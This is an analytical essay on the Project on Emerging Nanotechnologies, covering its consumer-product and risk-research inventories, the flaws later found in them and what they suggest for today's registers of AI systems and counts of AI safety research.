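# The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies as a model for tracking AI risks

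## What the project was and why it is compared with AI oversight

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies was a policy research programme in Washington, D.C., that studied the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a think tank that Congress created in 1968, launched it in 2005 with The Pew Charitable Trusts, a philanthropic organisation. At the time, products containing nanomaterials were reaching shops faster than anyone was studying or regulating them. The project's staff kept a public list of consumer goods that reportedly contained nanomaterials (the product inventory) and a list of studies on the risks (the research inventory). They also published reports on gaps in American law.

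Groups that now track the risks of artificial intelligence do comparable work. They keep registers of AI systems, count safety research and collect reports of harm. Andrew Maynard, the project's chief science advisor until 2010, now writes about AI, and in 2023 he argued that the field should learn from nanotechnology.

### What nanotechnology meant in 2005

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and parts roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. The nanotechnology on sale was mostly ingredients, though the word also brought microscopic robots to mind. *Managing Safely The Gigantic Future of Very Small Things* (2007), an article in the Pew Charitable Trusts' own magazine, gives examples including zinc oxide in sunscreen, carbon nanotubes that stiffen tennis rackets and bicycle frames, and a mineral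 in toothpaste that strengthens enamel.

These ingredients were awkward for regulators, who could no longer judge how dangerous a substance was from its name. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Andrew Maynard's (2008) testimony to a House of Representatives committee, illustrates the problem with a knife and a skillet. Both are mostly iron, but their shapes give them different uses and different ways of injuring people. Anyone can see those shapes and work out how to handle each object safely. The shape of a nanomaterial matters just as much, but it is invisible to the naked eye. Nanometre-sized titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder, and only advanced microscopes reveal the structure that gives it new uses and, possibly, new ways of causing harm.

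Rules on toxic materials often limit exposure by mass, but in a very small particle a fifth of the atoms may be on the surface, so an ounce of such particles can be far more reactive than an ounce of ordinary dust. Small particles can also travel through the body. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported that a University of Rochester team led by Günter Oberdörster tracked nanoparticles that rats had inhaled and found that they could reach the liver in four hours. Over a week, some moved up the olfactory nerves into the brain, bypassing the barrier that keeps most foreign molecules out. Findings like these gave toxicologists reason to doubt that tests and limits based on chemical composition would catch every hazard, though they did not establish that sunscreen or toothpaste was hurting anyone.

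### Founders, money and people

The US government was promoting nanotechnology heavily. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research in the field, and Congress put it into law in December 2003. Roco (2023), in *NNI at 20 years*, counted more than thirty participating agencies and about $40 billion of public investment by 2023. The initiative does not control the agencies' budgets, so its coordinators could recommend risk research but not make an agency fund it. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told Pew's magazine that public agencies had an especially strong duty to be vigilant about nanotechnology because it was "really a government initiative".

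In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, the main body it had for studying new technologies and advising members on their consequences. Evan Michelson, a policy scholar at New York University, treated the project as part of a later shift of assessment work from government to non-governmental organisations. In passages that appear in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *New Case Study Explores Influence of PEN Efforts* (2013), he raised concerns about how such organisations could be accountable to the public and who, if anyone, should be responsible for anticipating a technology's long-term effects.

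David Rejeski, the project's director, had spent six years at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had represented the Environmental Protection Agency at the White House Council on Environmental Quality. He wanted nanotechnology to succeed and presented risk research as a way to protect it. In a 2007 talk at Harvard, he warned that somewhere in the field was "an accident waiting to happen" that would frighten investors and turn the public against the technology. He expected the accident to result from bad practices rather than bad luck.

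Maynard came to the project from government. He had trained in aerosol physics, led a research team at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental implications in 2004 and 2005. Maynard (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates his time at the project from 15 August 2005 to 31 March 2010. When he told Congress that federal risk research lacked a strategy, he was criticising a system he had recently helped to coordinate, so he knew it unusually well but was hardly a detached observer.

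The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *About Us* described the project as "not an advocate either for, or against, particular nanotechnologies", but the project did take positions on policy. Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least a tenth of federal nanotechnology research money for environment, health and safety. J. Clarence Davies, a senior advisor who had co-written the plan that created the Environmental Protection Agency, called for urgent regulatory oversight. In its first two years, the project also supported an agreement between the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, which together wrote a voluntary framework for handling the risks of nanoscale materials.

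### How the project ended

The project appears to have wound down in the mid-2010s, though the evidence does not establish an exact date. Pew funded it at first and then withdrew. According to an undated note later added to its 2007 article, Pew is "no longer active in this line of work". The Wilson Center kept funding the project through its Science and Technology Innovation Program, and the project described that funding as ongoing in October 2013. The last recorded year of heavy updating is 2014, and neither founder appears to have announced a formal closure.

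The project is dormant, but its website is still online. In 2008 Maynard gave Congress a web address ending in .org, and the pages are now at one ending in .tech. They still describe the work in the present tense, including the 2013 statement about continuing funds, so a visitor could easily think the project is active.

The Wilson Center shrank sharply in 2025. In March, President Trump signed an executive order that cut it back to the minimum its founding law requires. In April, the administration put nearly all of its staff, about 130 people, on leave, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*. By September, Bravender (2025), in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*, described it as "a shell of its former self", with events cancelled and a much smaller staff. The Center has since named emerging technology as one of four research areas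 and promised a revived fellowship programme, and in November 2026 its website was still online, with an archive of older work. The cuts probably did not end the nanotechnology project, which had gone quiet about a decade earlier, but they do show how much a public record can depend on the condition of the institution that hosts it.

### Anticipatory governance

Scholars usually discuss the project in terms of anticipatory governance, which means preparing for a technology's effects through foresight, public engagement and early research instead of waiting for harm. Historically, oversight has usually come after harm. The US Food and Drug Administration was created largely because of writers such as Upton Sinclair, who exposed filthy meatpacking plants in 1906, and the car industry went half a century with hardly anyone checking the safety of its products. Anticipatory governance was not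 unique to the project, since Roco lists anticipatory governance of societal implications among the aims of the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

Michelson (2013) makes the fullest case that the project put the idea into practice. *The Train Has Left the Station* describes four strategies: drawing on outside experts, producing research that crosses disciplines, considering the future in policy analysis, and building a brand for communication. Davies, whose main post was at the research institute Resources for the Future, is a good example of the outside expertise. As for the brand, readers had downloaded the project's first ten reports 26,823 times by early autumn 2007. Michelson also stresses the project's position between communities that seldom met. Toxicologists, companies, campaigners and regulators all took part in its work.

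Michelson expanded the study into a book, *Assessing the Societal Implications of Emerging Technologies* (2016), which adds the parallel case of synthetic biology. Its publisher quotes praise from several specialists, including David Guston of Arizona State University, who commended its perspective on non-governmental organisations in anticipatory governance. Michelson had been a research associate at the project, which explains the book's detail but is also a reason to want confirmation from someone who had not worked there. A list of strategies can show that the staff attempted anticipatory governance, but showing that policy changed as a result would require a comparison with what agencies would have done anyway.

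Michelson found that the project received the most attention for its analysis of nanotechnology in consumer products already on sale, which doesn't fit the label well. He draws the practical lesson that people who want others to consider the future have to make it relevant in the present. The lesson is fair, but it implies that the public responded more to a catalogue of existing goods than to any forecast.

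Denis Loveridge, a foresight scholar at the University of Manchester, was more critical. In *Assessing the societal implications of emerging technologies*, a review of Michelson's book, Loveridge (2016) criticised the project's mission statement, which promised that risks would be "anticipated, properly understood, and effectively managed". He argued that new technologies are complex and that complexity makes ignorance inevitable, so reliable anticipation is close to impossible and understanding is incomplete. Such a mission statement therefore raises expectations that nobody can meet. He reported that the product inventory is said to be biased towards the present and away from the future developments that nanotechnology's planners had in view. He also asked whether anticipatory governance would have changed the course of plastic microbeads, the abrasives in cleaning products that end up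 in the sea and in fish.

Loveridge's objection is sound against anyone who promises to predict harms. It is weaker against keeping lists, since a person can record what is on sale, or what research agencies are funding, without predicting anything. But if the product inventory escapes the criticism because it describes the present, its popularity is weak evidence that anticipation works, and the project's most useful work may have been the work that involved the least anticipation.

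### The comparison with AI

"Twenty years ago, nanotechnology was the artificial intelligence of its time," Maynard and Sean Dudley wrote in The Conversation in October 2023, summarising their commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They accept that the two technologies are very different, but compare how people responded to them. Governments hailed nanotechnology as the next industrial revolution, workers feared for their jobs, and campaign groups such as the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth disputed that it was safe. There was also a doomsday scenario called "gray goo", from the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, in which self-copying machines consume everything on the planet.

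People working in nanotechnology remembered the backlash against genetically modified crops and feared another. According to Maynard and Dudley, they responded by involving activists, educators and other outsiders as well as scientists, and much of this work went through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Maynard and Dudley credit this broad engagement with laying the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. To them, AI policy in 2023 looked far more closed. The White House was consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They wanted AI developers and governments to engage early with people who may not understand the engineering but can judge how AI will affect them.

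The recommendation is sensible, though the history behind it is harder to verify. Nanotechnology might have prospered without the engagement, because funding continued or because the feared disasters never happened. Maynard was also more critical of the initiative at the time than his later praise suggests. In 2007 he told Pew's magazine that the initiative's work on research priorities was "by no stretch of the imagination a research strategy that will deliver results". Both judgements can be right, since an agency can consult widely and still neglect to study the hazards. If so, wide consultation does not remove the need for someone outside government to check the agencies' work.

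Other writers have drawn lessons for AI from earlier technologies without relying on the project. *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) derives six from the literature on emerging technologies, including a balanced role for government, civil society and business, and international collaboration. In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), a Greenpeace campaigner who had worked on nanotechnology regretted the time spent "worrying about the 'ology'" instead of finding out which things were dangerous, and thought about ten years had been lost as a result. The remark is relevant to any list organised around a technology's name, such as "nano" or "AI", because such a list mixes harmless and hazardous things.

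None of these works shows that anyone modelled an AI database on the project, and no builder of such a database is known to have named it as a template. Maynard and Dudley's article is about who takes part in decisions and does not discuss inventories. The resemblance between the project's lists and today's AI registers is an analogy, and different people may have built similar tools because they faced similar problems.

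Maynard's more recent writing on AI has moved further from the project's methods. In *Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's CEO reveals a very human vulnerability* (Maynard, 2026), a newsletter post of 12 November, he argues that an engineering approach to safety misses social and political dangers. He calls those that companies overlook "orphan risks", and he defines risk broadly, as a threat to anything people value now or might value later. Two months earlier he had put online *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026), a collection of analyses that tests Huang's view that AI safety is an engineering problem against more than thirty case histories from the European Environment Agency. Anthropic's Claude wrote much of it at Maynard's request and under his review, and the collection distinguishes the views he has stated from those it infers.

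Nanomaterials and AI systems differ in ways that matter for anyone keeping a list of them. A tub of titanium dioxide stays titanium dioxide, but a company can change an AI system overnight and keep its name, so that last month's test results describe a version users can no longer access. Each additional kilogram of a nanomaterial has to be made in a factory, which an inspector can visit. But anyone who has a downloadable AI model can copy it at almost no cost, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

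A single language model can also have many uses, and may tutor a child, write software and sort job applications in the same afternoon, whereas a carbon nanotube in a racket frame only stiffens the racket. In Maynard's kitchen, people could tell from a tool's shape how to handle it, but the hazard of a general-purpose model depends heavily on who is using it and for what. An entry that gives only a product and its maker leaves out most of that information.

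The project could also set aside its field's doomsday scenario, gray goo. Its staff judged gray goo to be no danger, and Drexler himself repudiated the possibility, so the project could concentrate on particles in ordinary goods. It therefore never tried to monitor a catastrophic risk that experts still took seriously, which is one of the tasks people now set for AI oversight.

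## Listing the products on the market

The product inventory began in 2005 as a static document listing 54 consumer goods. By 10 March 2006, when the project put a searchable version online, its staff had found 212. Pew (2006) noted in announcing the launch that the US government was relying on a private firm's estimate of about 80. "Most people talked about such products in the future tense," Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center recalled in Physics Today's *Taking stock of the nanotechnology consumer products market* (2014), and the staff wanted to show what was already on sale.

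### How a product got onto the list

Staff found products by searching the web and following up leads from news articles and mailing lists. The project's *Background* page gives three conditions that most entries met: consumers could readily buy the product, the manufacturer or another source identified it as nano-based, and the claim appeared reasonable. Staff did not test the products and at first did not try to verify manufacturers' claims. They used only online information so that anyone with an internet connection could check an entry.

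This method let a small staff cover dozens of countries, but it made the list depend on how companies marketed their products. The list would probably miss companies that didn't mention their nanomaterials, and it might include ones that used "nano" as a slogan. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech consumer products inventory launched* quotes a commentator who immediately complained that plenty of companies used the word to benefit from the buzz.

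The first corrections came within days. Staff had listed a chocolate-flavoured chewing gum that Forbes magazine had named among the top ten nanotechnology products of 2005. The company's chief executive told the New York Times that its nanoscale confections were prototypes and weren't gum. The founder of a cosmetics firm told NPR that the particles in its eye and lip serum now seemed too big to qualify. Staff removed both products in April 2006. They could have caught either mistake by asking the company, as the reporters did.

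In August 2009 staff began marking products as archived when they could no longer find them online, with a link to a saved copy of the web page where possible. They later also archived products still on sale whose makers had dropped the nano claim. The project's *Archive* holds 761 entries, including silver-treated socks, toothpaste and a cutting board.

### The growth figures

The total passed 1,000 in August 2009 and reached 1,814 by March 2015, but published counts for the years between conflict. Researchers at Virginia Tech, who rebuilt the inventory from 2012, later published a table that lists 1,015 products for each of 2009, 2010 and 2011 and reports no data collection in 2010 or 2011, but their accompanying text puts the 2011 total at 1,314. The project's *Updates* log supports the higher figure. It records that staff added 303 products on 10 March 2011, bringing the total to 1,317.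 The table's jump of more than 400 products in 2012 therefore probably includes several hundred that staff had added a year earlier.

A lack of money may explain the thin record. According to R&D World's *Nanomaterials inventory improved to help consumers, scientists track products* (2013), the project lost its funding in 2009, but the log shows that some work continued.

The totals are also cumulative, so they include archived products. In 2013 the researchers added 190 products and archived 288, and the total rose by 190. The Wilson Center's *Inventory Finds Increase in Consumer Products Containing Nanoscale Materials* (2013) therefore described the 1,628 products in the inventory as introduced "since 2005". By 2015 the researchers and their predecessors had archived about 34% of the 1,814 entries, which would leave roughly 1,200 still on sale with a nano claim.

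### An outside check in 2010

David Berube, a communication professor at North Carolina State University, led the most detailed outside check of the inventory, *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies – Consumer Product Inventory Evaluated* (Berube, Searson and colleagues, 2010). In January 2010, his team searched the inventory for the words carbon, gold, silver and iron, coded all 391 matching entries and visited the linked websites. They confirmed that 193 products (49%) were available and found that 80 (20%) were not. They could not tell for the other 118 (30%), often because links were dead or a site gave no way to buy the product. About 39% of the products came from companies that sold to other businesses, even though the inventory was meant to list consumer goods.

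The availability figures are the strongest part of the study, because anyone could repeat the exercise by following the links. They cover only four materials, though, so the 49% may not hold for the whole inventory.

The result for iron is much weaker. Berube and colleagues reported that 20 of 23 iron entries did not seem to use iron nanotechnology, but a search for "iron" also returns flat irons and curling irons. A curling iron with a silver nanoparticle coating could belong on the list and still count as a failure in this test. The coders also judged nanotechnology content mostly from company websites, as the project's staff had, so they could not establish what was in the products, except that the racket maker Babolat told them by email that its rackets, which the inventory listed under carbon, contained no carbon nanoparticles.

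Berube and colleagues aimed their warning mainly at people who cited the inventory. They found more than 700 academic publications that did so, many of which treated the number of entries as a measure of the market. Stacey Frederick, a research scientist at Duke University, told Physics Today that it was unfair to blame the inventory for this, given the disclaimers on its website and the lack of other figures to cite. Frederick had a point, but few people who repeated the number would have seen the disclaimers, and the project encouraged this use of it. In its August 2009 press release, *Nanotech-enabled Consumer Products Top the 1,000 Mark*, the project led with the count and used its growth to argue that regulators were unprepared.

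### The redesign and its five grades

The repair began when Maynard talked with a friend at Virginia Tech, Matthew Hull, who offered the university's help. Researchers there used $25,000 from the university to survey 68 specialists and add fields for each nanomaterial's composition, size, place in the product and likely route into the body. They released the new version in October 2013.

They also graded the evidence behind each nano claim, under the heading "How much we know". The table lists the five grades, and its last column illustrates each one with an invented product, SiftWell, whose maker claims that an AI model ranks job applicants.

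| Grade | Evidence that the product contains a nanomaterial | Illustration: the claim that AI ranks SiftWell's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extensively verified | The maker gives technical details, and independent tests or several publications confirm them for this product | The maker publishes a technical file, and two outside laboratories examine SiftWell and confirm that a model does the ranking |
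| 2. Verified | The maker gives technical details, and an outside document describes the nanomaterial | The maker names its model, and an independent paper describes that model but not SiftWell |
| 3. Manufacturer-supported | The maker provides a data sheet or microscope images | The maker publishes a technical file, which nobody outside has confirmed |
| 4. Unsupported | The maker claims to use nanotechnology and gives no details | The website advertises "AI-powered ranking" and nothing more |
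| 5. Not advertised by manufacturer | Someone other than the maker supplies the claim | The maker never mentions AI, but a newspaper reports that a model ranks the applicants |

Grade 5 is a separate category rather than the lowest grade. The published definition reserved it for products that someone had shown to contain nanomaterials, but on the website a news story or a shop's description is enough. Products can therefore receive the same grade whether the evidence is a laboratory finding or a retailer's guess.

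The grades also rate only the evidence that a product contains an ingredient. SiftWell could receive grade 1 and still rank applicants unfairly, just as a well-documented nanomaterial could be toxic. Among the real entries, an engine-oil additive containing tungsten disulfide particles received grade 1, supported by research papers, while a climbing axe made of "Nanoflex" steel received grade 4, supported only by a line of advertising.

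The Virginia Tech researchers found that 71% of products, like the axe, lacked enough information to support their claims, and only nine products reached grade 1. Their summary puts the number of unsupported products at 1,288, which is 71% of all 1,814 in the inventory, but their detailed results say they graded only 1,259. The 1,288 seems to come from applying the percentage to the full inventory. They probably judged about 890 products unsupported, which is 71% of those they graded.

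The researchers hoped outsiders would fill the gaps. Anyone could request an account and suggest changes, which a curator would check before publishing. By the time they reported the results, 557 people had requested accounts, but only about ten with no connection to the research team had suggested an edit. The redesign made the inventory much more transparent about its evidence but brought in little new evidence. Manufacturers had little reason to supply data that might invite scrutiny, and scientists would have been doing unpaid clerical work.

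### What a count of products can measure

Even a perfectly verified list would not have shown how much nanomaterial people were exposed to, because each product counted as one entry however many units it sold, and most entries gave no concentration. Silver was in 24% of the products in the 2015 inventory, more than any other nanomaterial, but world production of silver nanoparticles was only about 2% of that of nanoscale titanium dioxide by mass. Silver appeared so often because companies advertised it as an antibacterial ingredient.

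Computer chips distorted the count in both directions. The Virginia Tech researchers thought nanoscale electronics were "grossly underrepresented", because phone and computer makers seldom advertised the size of their transistors. But Dexter Johnson complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Reconsidering The One Thousand Nanotech Consumer Product Inventory* that staff had listed individual PCs and Macs as separate nanotechnology products because of the chips inside. Depending on how staff counted chips, they could add one generic entry, dozens of computers or nearly every electronic device on sale. The choice would not change anyone's exposure, since the chips are sealed inside the machines.

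The inventory was more useful as a source of products to test. Marina Quadros of Virginia Tech used it to choose some of the children's products for a study with two federal agencies. The study found that fabrics, a plush toy and other items released silver mostly into urine and sweat, which the inventory alone could not have shown.

Rejeski used the inventory's totals to forecast its growth. In August 2009 he expected close to 1,600 products within two years if the pace held, but staff had listed only 1,317 by March 2011. *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* (Rejeski, 2011) then reported a straight-line projection of 1,700 products by 2013. The line fitted the earlier totals almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 means every point is on the line). The inventory had 1,628 products in October 2013, about 4% fewer than projected.

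The near miss makes the forecast look better than it was. Between March 2006 and March 2011 the total grew by about 221 products a year. At that pace it would have reached 1,700 around the end of 2012 and about 1,900 by October 2013, so the size of the error depends on which part of 2013 Rejeski meant. The method had also changed, because a newly funded team was searching hard for products after several years of little funding. A cumulative total almost never falls, so it is easy to fit a rising line to it, and the slope depends on how many hours people spend searching as well as on what companies sell. Rejeski also suggested, in the project's March 2011 release *Nanotech-enabled Consumer Products Continue to Rise*, that the number could reach 3,400 by 2020. Four years later the total was nearly 400 below a steady path to that number.

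### France's compulsory register

France tried to obtain the missing information by law. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year have had to declare it to a national register called R-Nano. Service Public's *On-line reporting of substances in the nanoparticulate state (R-Nano)* gives the deadline as 1 May each year. Companies report what the substance is, how much they handle and what it is for, so officials have the tonnages that the American inventory lacked. Santé publique France's *Dispositif national EpiNano* (2025) puts the declared total at 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes a year.

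Mandatory reporting did not produce good data. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, reviewed 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017. In *Nanomaterials* (2020), it reported that 90% of the data on the materials' characteristics, such as size and surface area, were unusable, and that only 10% of the information on their use was correct. ANSES blamed exemptions that the government had granted to make reporting easier, and recommended a system for checking the quality of entries. Confidentiality rules also kept much of the information on the substances' identity from the public.

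The register leaves out different information from the inventory. The law aims to trace a nanomaterial from its maker or importer to the last professional user, according to *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), the official report on the 2025 declarations. It does not follow the material to the shopper. The duty to declare covers loose nanomaterials, nanomaterials that can escape from a mixture, and goods designed to release them, so a finished racket with nanotubes locked into its frame would probably fall outside it. Officials can learn how many tonnes of titanium dioxide entered the country but not which sunscreen someone bought. They also do not know how many workers are exposed, a number that Santé publique France still described as undetermined in 2025.

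Steffi Friedrichs, who headed the Nanotechnology Industries Association, told Physics Today that its members opposed compulsory reporting and that inventories based on product claims tended to become "lists of shame".

### Two registers of AI systems

The AI Agent Index resembles the product inventory. Academic researchers compile it, mainly from public information, and cannot make anyone answer their questions. It covers AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The first edition, in early 2025, described 67 agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) described 30 prominent agents in more detail, with 45 items of information for each. The researchers invited the developers to correct their entries.

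The researchers check what a developer has disclosed and do not test the agent, but they treat missing information as a finding. For 25 of the 30 agents they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing on testing by outsiders. This is more useful than a count of agents because it shows which companies left out which information. The index still misses less prominent agents and any that a company uses only internally, and its second edition describes agents only as they were at the end of 2025.

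The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems is closer to the French register. The AI Act requires companies to register systems intended for the sensitive uses it lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, before putting them on the market. They enter the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. A company that decides its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk must register that decision too. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private employers and banks do not have to.

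The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for these uses, including compulsory registration, to 2 December 2027. It is too early to judge the quality of the entries, but the design could lead to some of the problems that ANSES found. Companies write their own entries and, for most of the listed uses, assess their own compliance. National authorities can investigate afterwards, but nobody has to test a system before its entry appears. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that the public cannot see. AI built into products such as medical devices follows separate rules.

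SiftWell is a hiring tool, so it would have to be in the database if its maker sold it in the EU. Its entry would be roughly grade 3 evidence, since the maker would supply the information. A private employer could then use SiftWell to reject thousands of applicants without adding anything to the public record.

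## Checking how much research addresses risk

In 2005 the US government was spending about $1 billion a year on nanotechnology, and outsiders could not tell how much of it paid for research on risk. The National Nanotechnology Initiative first estimated $100 million a year. Critics objected that this included work with no obvious connection to risk, and the initiative lowered its estimate to $38.5 million, but it did not publish a list of the studies it had counted. The project's staff therefore compiled their own list, the research inventory, and added up the spending on each study.

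### How staff graded the studies

Staff gathered descriptions of government-funded studies and read the published abstracts. They graded each study by how closely it addressed risk and estimated its annual funding. Then they put the list online and compared their totals with the government's. Some agencies were reluctant to supply information, so the list had gaps.

The 2005 version had a broad category and a narrow one. The broad category covered any research with some bearing on risk, including work on new applications and on accidental nanoparticles such as welding fumes. The narrow category, highly relevant research, covered only studies that focused specifically on the risks of engineered nanomaterials.

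By 2008 staff were using four grades, which Maynard defined in an annex to his testimony to Congress:

- **High:** most of the work deals explicitly with health, environmental or safety implications. One example is an Environmental Protection Agency study of how swallowed nanoparticles affect genes in the colon.
- **Substantial:** the work has another purpose but is clearly informative about risk, such as research on nanoparticles that carry drugs into solid tumours.
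- **Some:** the work is about an application and may produce useful safety data along the way. Staff put a fibre-optic glucose sensor here.
- **Marginal:** the work is basic science or instrument building with a slight connection to risk.

Because an abstract describes only what researchers intend to study, the inventory measured attention to risk rather than knowledge of it. Funding was harder to determine than the grades. For the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, staff multiplied the agency's $3.1 million total by the share of its studies that were highly relevant, which gave $1.9 million.

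### The 2005 comparison

Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, compared the results with the official estimate. The government reported $38.5 million of risk research, or 3.6% of the roughly $1.06 billion nanotechnology budget. Staff found $30.6 million (2.9%) of broadly relevant research, of which $10.8 million (1% of the budget) was highly relevant.

Maynard thought the $8 million gap between the official figure and his broad figure could be due to different reporting periods or, more likely, to agencies not disclosing everything. He considered the $28 million gap between the official figure and his narrow figure too large to explain this way, and he questioned the basis of the government's number.

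Most of that $28 million gap, however, comes from how the two sides defined risk research. About $20 million of it disappears under the broad category. Most of the gap also comes from one agency, the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. The government credited the foundation with $24 million of risk research, while staff found $19 million of broadly relevant work there but only $2.5 million that was highly relevant. The two sides largely disagreed about whether to count the foundation's general science.

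### Seven totals for 2006

In early 2008 the initiative published a list of 246 studies, with a stated value of $68 million for 2006. This gave the project's staff a set of official entries to grade, which they had lacked three years earlier. They judged 62 of the studies, worth about $13 million, to be highly relevant.

The list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, a general research facility. Staff attributed $28.6 million a year to it and graded it marginal. The initiative gave no amounts for individual entries, so readers could not tell how much of the laboratory's budget, if any, was in the $68 million.

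Staff also knew of risk studies that the initiative had left out. Adding them raised the project's figure for highly relevant research to $20.4 million. The official list therefore included studies that didn't belong and missed others that did, which supports Maynard's complaint that the government did not know what it was funding.

His presentation favoured the lower number, though. He told the committee that the United States had spent $13 million on highly relevant research, compared with Europe's $24 million. He gave the higher US figure of $20.4 million, which closes most of that gap, only in a footnote and an annex.

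In *Nanotechnology* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separately checked 119 studies that five agencies had reported as mainly about risk in the 2006 fiscal year. Team members independently reviewed abstracts and grant applications, then discussed doubtful cases with the agencies and changed their minds where the evidence justified it. They concluded that 22 of the studies, worth about $7 million of a reported $37 million, were not mainly about risk.

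Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Agency officials told the auditors that they had put such work under risk because no other category fitted better. They also had no guidance on how to divide a study's budget between categories, and the White House budget office reviewed only combined totals. The errors seem more likely to have come from a poorly designed reporting system than from an attempt to inflate the figures.

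The table shows how much the 2006 total depends on the list and the definition. The fourth column gives each amount as a share of the $1.3 billion that agencies spent on nanotechnology that year.

| What the total includes | Who counted | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 246 officially listed studies | National Nanotechnology Initiative | $68 million | 5.2% |
| Studies that agencies reported as mainly about risk | National Nanotechnology Initiative | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
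| The same studies without the 22 misclassified ones | GAO | about $30 million | 2.3% |
| The project's wider list, graded high or substantial | Maynard | $37.8 million | 2.9% |
| The project's wider list, graded high only | Maynard | $20.4 million | 1.6% |
| The 246 listed studies, graded high or substantial | Maynard | $28.9 million | 2.2% |
| The 246 listed studies, graded high only | Maynard | $12.8 million | 1% |

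The largest total is more than five times the smallest. None is simply the right one, because toxicologists may learn something useful from a drug-delivery study that wasn't designed for that purpose. GAO noted that the National Institutes of Health was doing such work and that the official risk total didn't include it. Two of the totals are nearly identical, at $37.7 million and $37.8 million, although different people reached them from different lists.

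The project's narrow category also changed. In 2005 it covered only engineered nanomaterials, but the 2006 analysis also included research that applied to nanoparticles from any source. The highly relevant entries for 2006 include an asthma programme at $948,159 and a study of ultrafine particles from cars. The increase from $10.8 million to $20.4 million therefore does not show that spending doubled in one year.

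Readers can check Maynard's figures because he published the entries. His annex lists 69 highly relevant studies rather than 62, with a note that agencies did not fund all of them in 2006. The 53 studies with listed amounts total about $11 million, and estimates for some of the other 16 may account for the rest of his $12.8 million.

### What the list revealed about priorities

A more practical use of the research inventory was to see what scientists were neglecting, but the arguments over totals drew attention away from this. Maynard counted the studies in the 2005 list of how engineered nanomaterials affect five parts of the body. He found 24 on the lungs, five on the skin, two on the nervous system, two on the heart and blood vessels, and none on the gut. Companies were already selling food and supplements that they said contained nanomaterials, and about a third of the goods in the product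 inventory were meant to be swallowed or put on the skin.

The focus on lungs may have been justified, since workers who handle loose powders can inhale them and animal studies had already found lung inflammation from carbon nanotubes. Maynard asked whether agencies had weighed the risks or whether lung toxicologists just happened to be more active in the field. The absence of any gut research is harder to defend, and that finding does not depend on exactly where staff drew the line between grades. By 2008 the official list included the colon study, funded at $100,000 a year.

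Maynard also compared research spending with product counts. Among six common types of nanomaterial, carbon received about $6.3 million of the $7.9 million spent on risk research (80%) but was in only 34% of the listed products. Silver was in 30%. He called the exercise "very subjective", and the product counts depended on what companies chose to advertise, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Product counts also don't measure toxicity, and agencies may have had good reason to study nanotubes first.

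### The 2006 proposal and what followed

Maynard proposed that the government spend at least $100 million over two years on highly relevant research, which meant raising annual spending by about $40 million. Agencies responsible for health and the environment would lead the work, under a new group with the authority to set priorities and make sure agencies had the money. He suggested that industry share the cost, as it did at the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution.

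GAO was less critical of the existing arrangements. It found the agencies' process for setting priorities reasonable and their coordination generally effective, and it observed that central control would not fit the way the government normally funds research. Later in 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the strategy that this process had produced and found that it lacked essential elements, including clear goals and a plan for reaching them. Both findings can be true, because agencies can cooperate well without deciding what they most need to know.

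In his April 2008 testimony, Maynard reported that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, was adopting the project's inventory as the basis for an international database. The OECD planned to keep the relevance grades and the funding figures. This is the best-documented influence of the project's research work, because the later database used the same method.

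Agencies reported about $90 million of risk research for 2010, more than twice the 2006 figure, but there is no good evidence that the project caused the increase. Others had been asking for more money too. In 2005, before Maynard made his smaller request, the campaign group Environmental Defense called for at least $100 million a year. Members of Congress were also pressing the agencies, and several senators requested the GAO audit.

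It is also unclear how much of the $90 million went to the kind of research Maynard wanted. GAO had recommended better guidance on what to report as risk research, but nobody issued any, and GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. If highly relevant research still made up about 28% of the official total, as it did in 2005, it would have received roughly $25 million, half of what Maynard had asked for each year. This is only an illustration, since the share may have changed.

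### Counting AI safety research

The same method could work for AI research that has public abstracts. In 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to sort articles by title and abstract, and estimated that about 2% of AI articles published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the estimate is a poor guide to the field in late 2026. It also doesn't show how much was spent on safety research, because a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or many millions.

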